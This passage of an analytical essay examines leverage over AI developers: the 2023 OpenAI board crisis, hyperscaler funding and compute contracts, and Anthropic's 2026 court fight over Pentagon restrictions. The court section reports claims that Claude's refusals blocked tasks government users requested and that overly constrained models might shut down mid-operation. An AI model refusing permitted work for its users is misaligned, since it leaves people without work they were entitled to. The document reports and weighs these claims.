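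The board wrote in its public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Toner later testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman told the jury that the directors had given him little justification either, according to Quartz (2026). The board also removed Brockman as a director. By that night he had resigned from the company, along with its head of research and a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

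By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., with papers ready to file on Monday morning. The directors were also looking for alternatives. Sutskever recalled a proposal that weekend for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He was very unhappy about it and the other directors were more supportive, but the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Lopatto, who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that the board also discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI.

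The board spent Sunday talking to Altman's side about his return, then hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. The same day, Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. That night he announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

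On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. By Field's count, more than 750 people signed within days, out of a workforce that news reports put at about 770. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that Monday morning that he had publicly written that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. At the trial he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He denied in his deposition that he had worried about losing his shares.

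Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging a sale in which employees could cash in some of their shares, at a valuation that news reports put at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, which gave employees a financial reason to want the old leadership back. But they also had a reason to hesitate before quitting, since they could lose shares they had not yet fully earned. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and unearned shares would cost roughly $25 billion.

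On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a board of three: the technology executive Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman returned as chief executive but not to the board, and he faced an internal investigation, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. OpenAI announced the deal late that night in California, when it was already Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast.

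### How Microsoft's offer changed the bargain

To see what the job offer did, suppose keeping OpenAI together is worth 100 points, which the directors and the employees who want Altman back have to divide. The points stand for everything in dispute, such as who runs the company and who sits on its board. Under the Nash formula, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted from the 100 points.

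| Situation | Staff's outside option | Board's outside option | Surplus | Staff get | Board gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job offer | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Offer improves the staff's fallback only | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Offer also worsens the board's fallback | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |

Without Microsoft's offer to hire everyone together, employees who quit have to find jobs one at a time and lose some of their shares, so their fallback is worth 30. The board can hope that most of them will stay under a new chief executive, which is worth 40 to it. The offer raises the staff's fallback to 60. It also makes a mass departure far more likely, so a board that refuses to settle will probably be left with an almost empty company, worth 10. The staff's payoff rises by 30 points, half of which comes from the drop in the board's fallback.

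This may overstate the effect, since the formula assumes that the talks could collapse at any moment. If the staff could wait and choose when to take the jobs, Muthoo's point about voluntary outside options applies, and the offer would raise their payoff only from 45 to 60. The staff's situation was probably between these two cases. People were already resigning, and Murati was asking Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk.

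The example also treats the directors as one person, but they disagreed. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said his own answer at that point was "definitely" no. In the example's terms, Toner might have valued an emptied OpenAI at 45 and Sutskever might have valued it at 10. If every director had valued it at 45, the two outside options would have totaled 105, more than any settlement could offer, and there would have been no deal.

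### Removing each cause in turn

Microsoft's job offer, which often gets the credit for Altman's return, made that return more likely, but the evidence doesn't show that he would have stayed out without it. Without the offer, the staff would still have had a grievance and somewhere to go. Employees were promising to resign before Nadella announced anything, and Nadella himself expected them to find other jobs. Courthouse News reported his testimony that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The offer gave everyone a single destination, which made a mass departure easier to organise and more credible. Some people even signed the employees' letter because of the offer, though they didn't want to go to Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that her colleagues would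 otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

Microsoft could also have backed the board. If Nadella had declined to hire anyone and publicly supported Shear, employees would have had to leave without the help of OpenAI's largest investor, and more of them might have waited. This is a better argument that Microsoft had decisive leverage than the job offer is. But Microsoft showed no sign of considering this, and nobody has testified that it would have kept the staff.

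Microsoft had influence over the new board but no veto. In text messages on 21 November, Altman asked Nadella and his colleagues about possible directors. They rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and neither joined. Summers joined even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called him "too risky". According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Nadella had reason to say this because Musk was suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI, but the choice of Summers supports his testimony.

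The case for the staff is stronger. Without their threat to resign, Shear would have had a working company to run, and Sutskever would not have had the reason he gave under oath for changing his mind. The employees had decisive leverage only as a group, and no single signature was decisive. If 500 resignations would have been enough to make the board give way and 750 people signed, 250 others would have had to withdraw before any one signer could make a difference, so each signer's degree of responsibility would be 1/251. The group had leverage because nobody could replace them within weeks, a condition that *AI 2027* predicts automation will remove.

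Only Altman could decide whether he was willing to come back, which gave him decisive leverage to prevent his own reinstatement. Around 2:30 on Monday morning he texted Murati that he was still willing to walk away if that would help. If he had done so and asked the staff to stay, they would have had nobody to reinstate. But he couldn't have forced the directors to take him back without the people who were ready to follow him. He may have helped to create that following, since McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

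The board's silence is the hardest cause to assess. Many people who might have supported the directors had no information on which to base that support. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation, and called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". Sutskever later thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. Still, publishing a list of examples on Friday might not have persuaded several hundred employees with shares to lose. Murati and Sutskever were sources for the complaints and the two employees who knew the most about them, yet both signed the letter. Murati texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors had walked her through all their reasons.

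Toner puts more weight on who would have explained the decision. She testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed a lot to it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati, as interim chief executive, had said on Friday afternoon that she had raised these problems herself, she would have been far more convincing than an unsigned statement. She may well have had decisive leverage that afternoon, and she is the only individual employee for whom this is plausible. But Toner's evidence is a guess about how others would have reacted, from someone whose own decision had failed.

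### Whether the board could have held out

Nobody could force the directors to resign. After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the four board seats, so together they could have voted down the settlement. The board therefore kept decisive leverage over Altman's return until the end, but it could no longer both keep him out and keep the company's staff.

Some evidence suggests the directors were prepared to accept that loss. When Altman asked whether it was time to send them the employees' letter, Murati said it wouldn't matter because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and only wanted Altman's "hand" off AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). D'Angelo, however, had been trying to get his colleagues to agree on a new board. The directors who held out until Tuesday gained something by it, since Altman returned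 without a board seat and faced an investigation.

The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was credible if Nadella meant what he said in his deposition. He said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to go to Microsoft's competitors, so he would have hired them once they began to leave. The board might still have gained more by testing the threat, because signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job.

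Holding out might not have served the board's purpose either. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so Altman and most of the researchers could have continued similar work at Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders. The nonprofit would have kept legal control over what remained of OpenAI. Refusing to settle could still have appealed to a director who thought slowing Altman down for a year was worth destroying OpenAI, but it could not have kept the researchers under the oversight of a safety-minded board.

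### The board's powers after the crisis

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than a concern about product safety or OpenAI's finances. The review cleared the way for Altman to rejoin the board that month. By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Altman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the 2023 texts. If removal took a simple majority of all eight, five of the other seven members would have to vote to remove Altman against his will.

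When OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, which Nadella acknowledged at the trial was more than the nonprofit's stake. People Matters says the change preserved nonprofit oversight. In formal terms that is right, because under the terms OpenAI announced, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, whatever its share of the stock. The foundation can therefore still replace the chief executive through the company's board, although the employees can still threaten to leave.

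The nonprofit's board did give up one power that could have hurt Microsoft directly. Under the earlier contracts, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI. In 2023 the directors could have made that declaration by a vote among themselves, and it would have taken effect without employees' cooperation. Since October 2025 an independent panel has to make the declaration, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's rights to the technology now run through 2032 even if it does.

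## Control of money and computing power: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI in November 2023, but it owned the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Amazon and Google now supply much of Anthropic's computing power and own more than a quarter of its shares. All three are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres and rent out the computers in them. *AI 2027* barely mentions such companies. A contrasting view is that whoever funds an AI company and hosts its models decides what it does.

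### What a hyperscaler can withhold

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can get capital, data centres, chips and customers from a hyperscaler.

Capital gives an investor leverage only while some of it has yet to be paid. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts attached to Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on milestones for chip capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets. These terms can influence a developer without anyone at Google contacting it, because a developer that postpones a product may miss the target and lose the money.

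Data centres and chips give a supplier more immediate leverage, since a developer needs them every day. Chipmakers can also be lenders. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

Access to customers gives the cloud companies leverage because many businesses buy AI through a cloud account they already have. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices, while selling competing models. If one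 of them dropped Anthropic's models, Anthropic would lose sales, although some customers would presumably buy the same models through another cloud.

### Ownership, control and material influence

An investor can own part of a company without controlling what it does. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, spent 15 months working out how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out three levels of control. A controlling interest is full legal control. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy, including its strategic direction, without full legal control. Material influence is the ability to affect that policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, without being able to determine it.

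The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had such influence, then told the CMA in September 2024 about five critical inputs that gave Microsoft potential leverage. OpenAI obtained looser terms from Microsoft four months later, so it had some interest in complaining. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the crisis of November 2023.

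The evidence was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration never happened, and that company seems to have built its product on OpenAI's standard service instead. But OpenAI also raised money from new investors and, as Microsoft pointed out, launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's recently increased freedom to buy computing power elsewhere.

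BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quotes Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warning that the decision was not a "clean bill of health" on competition. Critics linked it to political pressure on the CMA at the time.

The CMA's question also differs from the test for decisive leverage. An investor that can't determine a company's policy in general may still be able to block one decision. OpenAI's restructuring is probably the best example. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its investor rights to gain more influence in the restructuring talks. The right is redacted in the published decision, but the CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Microsoft supported the restructuring when it went through in October 2025 and received a new contract the same day. If OpenAI needed Microsoft's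 consent, Microsoft was a veto player (an actor whose agreement is needed before a policy can change) and had decisive leverage over the restructuring.

### What the contracts say

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report usually doesn't identify which company agreed to what, because the law protects the companies' commercial secrets.

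At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave them advance notice of important decisions. Several restricted what the developer could do with other cloud companies. Investors received a share of the developers' revenue.

Several cloud companies gained access to their partners' models and training methods, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. This leaves an investor better placed if the partnership ends. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computers and data to continue the work alone.

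The contracts also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC's staff called "circular spending". In early 2025, the public figures for Anthropic's spending were at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. According to Lichtenberg, by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, it had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. It owes this money "regardless of actual usage".

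Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has moved towards fewer restrictions, in steps that the CMA, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) describe.

| Date | Computing power | OpenAI's models and products |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft is OpenAI's exclusive supplier | Microsoft has an exclusive licence that excludes AGI; OpenAI sells only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity and lets OpenAI build more with others, mainly for research and training | Outside developers can still reach OpenAI's models only through Azure |
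| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and covers models built after AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud |

OpenAI made concessions in return for some of this freedom. It made a large new commitment to Azure in January 2025 and the $250 billion commitment in October. It also gave up its sole right to declare that AGI had been achieved, which Fortune (2025) described as possible leverage over Microsoft. In April 2026 the two companies capped the total revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft and set the payments to end in 2030, however the technology develops. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

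Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but no votes. At the time of the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company, worth about $161 billion, and Google owned 13.4 per cent, worth about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would bring its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent. Amazon chose not to waive this cap, which suggests that it did not want to run Anthropic.

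### When a threat to cut off computing power works

Suppose a cloud company demands that a developer cancel a product, and threatens to switch off its computers if it refuses. Complying would cost the developer c and losing the computers would cost it L. If the developer thinks the supplier will carry out the threat with probability p, refusing costs it p × L on average. It should therefore give way only if

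p > c/L

Suppose the developer would lose 20 points by cancelling the product and 60 by losing the computers. It gives way if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the supplier will carry out its threat. If a second supplier could replace half the lost capacity, the loss from a cut-off falls to 30, and the developer gives way only if it thinks the chance is above two in three. If the second supplier could replace more than two-thirds of the capacity, the developer would lose less by holding out, even if the cut-off were certain.

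The value of p depends on what a cut-off would cost the supplier. Microsoft would lose a large share of its revenue. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue. Amazon would lose sales to Anthropic and damage its own investment in the company. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $16 billion, while Anthropic's minimum spending on Amazon's cloud averages about $11 billion a year. Owning shares in a customer therefore makes a threat to cut it off less believable.

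A chip shortage makes such a threat more believable because the supplier can rent the machines to somebody else while the developer struggles to find replacements. One cloud company wrote in an internal document obtained by the FTC that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment built for that partner or use it internally. In late 2023, developers were waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds.

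A cloud company can also apply pressure by delivering new machines late or serving other customers first. This harms its own business less than cutting a customer off, and is harder to prove. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first, or those of rival developers they had invested in. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also found that Microsoft had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds, but the details of how it did so are redacted from the published decision. This finding is better evidence of leverage than Anthropic's general warning, though it concerns sales rather than safety.

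A second supplier helps only if the developer can move its work there in time. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and the FTC's staff found signs that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. As of early 2025, Amazon and Google offered the AI chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer leaving one of those clouds might also have to rewrite its software for different chips. In a crisis as short as the one in *AI 2027*, a developer that started looking for another supplier when the threat arrived would be too late.

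Anthropic is better placed because it already rents from both Amazon and Google. If either company alone could keep Anthropic's essential work going, neither would have decisive leverage over whether that work continued, although the two together would. Anthropic's future commitments also extend beyond these two companies. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The minimum contracts with Amazon and Google are each about 15 per cent of that total or less. But many of the machines covered by these commitments may not exist yet, so Anthropic could depend on Amazon and Google much more in 2026 than the totals suggest.

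Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, according to Mowshowitz, and the sale was due to raise another $81.3 billion. An investor would not stop Anthropic's work soon by withholding its next payment, but Anthropic will eventually need far more money because it has $800 billion of commitments.

### The search for a changed safety decision

Neither the CMA nor the FTC's staff documented a case in which an investor made a developer change a safety measure, or release or hold back a model for safety reasons. This is limited evidence that no such case occurred, because both were investigating competition and published their findings with large parts removed. A private request from a chief executive also might not appear in any contract.

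Some contracts limited releases for commercial reasons. At least one in the FTC's study effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model independently before putting it on the investor's cloud. An investor whose cloud wasn't ready could therefore have delayed a release, but the FTC's staff gave no example of this. OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that it was "now able" to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. This implies that its earlier contract with Microsoft had restricted such releases. Showing that Microsoft had decisive leverage over a particular release would require evidence that OpenAI wanted to publish the model and that the contract stopped it.

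Microsoft had a more direct route to influence through the safety committee it shared with OpenAI, but Toner's complaint about that committee concerned Altman's honesty. She did not accuse Microsoft of overruling OpenAI. Amazon's warning about Anthropic's models figured in the federal decisions of May and June 2026. This may be an exception to the lack of cases, but it involved a government decision, not Amazon's rights as an investor.

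Investors may influence safety more through the money they promise than through any instruction. If Anthropic cut its testing short to meet one of the revenue targets Google set for it, Google would have influenced the decision without knowing about it. Lukes and Haglund argue that businesses have power over governments without lobbying them, and the same reasoning applies here. But Anthropic also wants revenue for its own reasons, so a hurried release would show Google's leverage only if Anthropic would have waited without the target.

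### Founders' votes and a delayed training run

Anthropic's founders have arranged its shares so that investors can't outvote them. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts that company's voting power at 50.1 per cent. On any question that this share can settle, the outcome therefore depends more on how the seven resolve their own disagreements than on how public shareholders vote.

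The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, directly elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on the share structure. But Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would weaken the directors' position in a crisis like OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign because they had no votes, while Anthropic's founders and staff could use their votes as well. The founders lose control once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the trust then becomes much more powerful.

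Eleven days after the share sale, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) announced a decision that an investor might have disliked. Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

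Amazon and Google had no votes to stop any of this. But the training delay was a weak test of their leverage, because Anthropic has to pay them for a minimum amount of computing power even if it doesn't use it. The pause in releases could cost them more, since they earn fees when customers buy Anthropic's models and own shares whose price depends on sales. If the pause lasted a year and Anthropic began to miss revenue targets, it would be a much better test of whether the founders can ignore their investors.

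The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's filing had suggested the company would do alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did so. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Competition may therefore constrain Anthropic's founders more than Amazon and Google do.

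Anthropic's leaders could decide when their own training run began, but they had much less power over when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be small partly because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate comes from a model and could easily be several times too high or too low, but even a ten-day postponement would be less than a quarter of the six weeks that Anthropic gave up.

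## A buyer's leverage: the Pentagon and its AI suppliers

Amazon and Google couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders, but a customer can pressure a company without votes. In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) tried to make Anthropic drop its last limits on military use of its Claude models.

A government can put pressure on a supplier in more ways than a private customer can. Like any customer, it can refuse to buy, and the seller loses one contract. If it buys from a whole industry, it can set standard terms for every supplier, so that a company that objects loses all of that government's business. It can also order its agencies and contractors to drop the company. The Pentagon and the president used all three powers against Anthropic within eight weeks.

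### From military bans to "any lawful use"

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company removed those words. In June Anthropic began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and in November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. The Pentagon had no standard terms for AI at the time, so the companies probably loosened their rules because they wanted the work.

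In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

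In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

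Hegseth's order made a compromise harder. An exception for Anthropic would break the Pentagon's own rule and encourage other suppliers to ask for the same. Amodei also committed himself publicly, in a January essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Muthoo warned that when both sides make such commitments, they can end up with no deal.

### The February deadline

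From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the district court's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats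 were inconsistent, since the designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting it off within days.

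Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Either Michael still expected a deal after the designation, or the Pentagon was using the designation to get better terms. Neither explanation fits well with his 2 March memo, which called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

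### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under the newer law to a different court.

| | Section 3252, from a law of 2010 | Section 4713, from a law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the conduct is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
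| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the section 3252 designation until her final ruling. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

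Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm, but gave more weight to the harm of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. They also noted that contractors could still use Claude on work for anyone other than the Pentagon. This designation was therefore much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced. Just Security had said of his announcement that designating a supplier does not give the secretary power to forbid contractors from doing any business with it.

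At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation.

Lin's final ruling in August favored Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

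In its September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the broader wording of section 4713. Because the law covers manipulation by "any person", the judges held that a supplier could create a risk without a hostile motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the law's other verbs, and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

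The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin applied a version of the counterfactual test. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have. She ruled that the government had failed to prove this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute became public. The appeals court instead found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

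The appeals court probably has the better explanation of what triggered the designation, since Hegseth had told Anthropic it could avoid one by accepting the term. Lin's explanation better fits the scale of the response, because a contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before his staff had made the formal findings, or why he tried to ban business that had nothing to do with the military.

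On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

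### Should a military depend on its supplier's rules?

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, and the dispute was mainly about who decides what a military may do with tools it has bought.

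The government's best evidence concerns what might happen during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. No commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

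Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more general version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Katsas's majority opinion raised the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

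Anthropic answered that its restrictions on defence work existed only in the contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its policy technically, or change or switch off a model already running on military systems. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned. The appeals court replied that the military would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The military does depend on Anthropic for this, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it, and Michael's memo did not explain why testing would fail to catch a problem.

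Lawfare argues that the government's reasoning would cover most of the software the government uses, because vendors routinely maintain and update their products. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson had the same worry about whichever company replaced Anthropic.

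The government's argument is a strong reason to buy from another supplier. It also gives some support to standard terms, because a military that uses several models can't easily follow a different list of forbidden uses for each. It is a much weaker reason to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, because such a ban would not make any military system more reliable. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it leave Anthropic.

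### The cost of refusing

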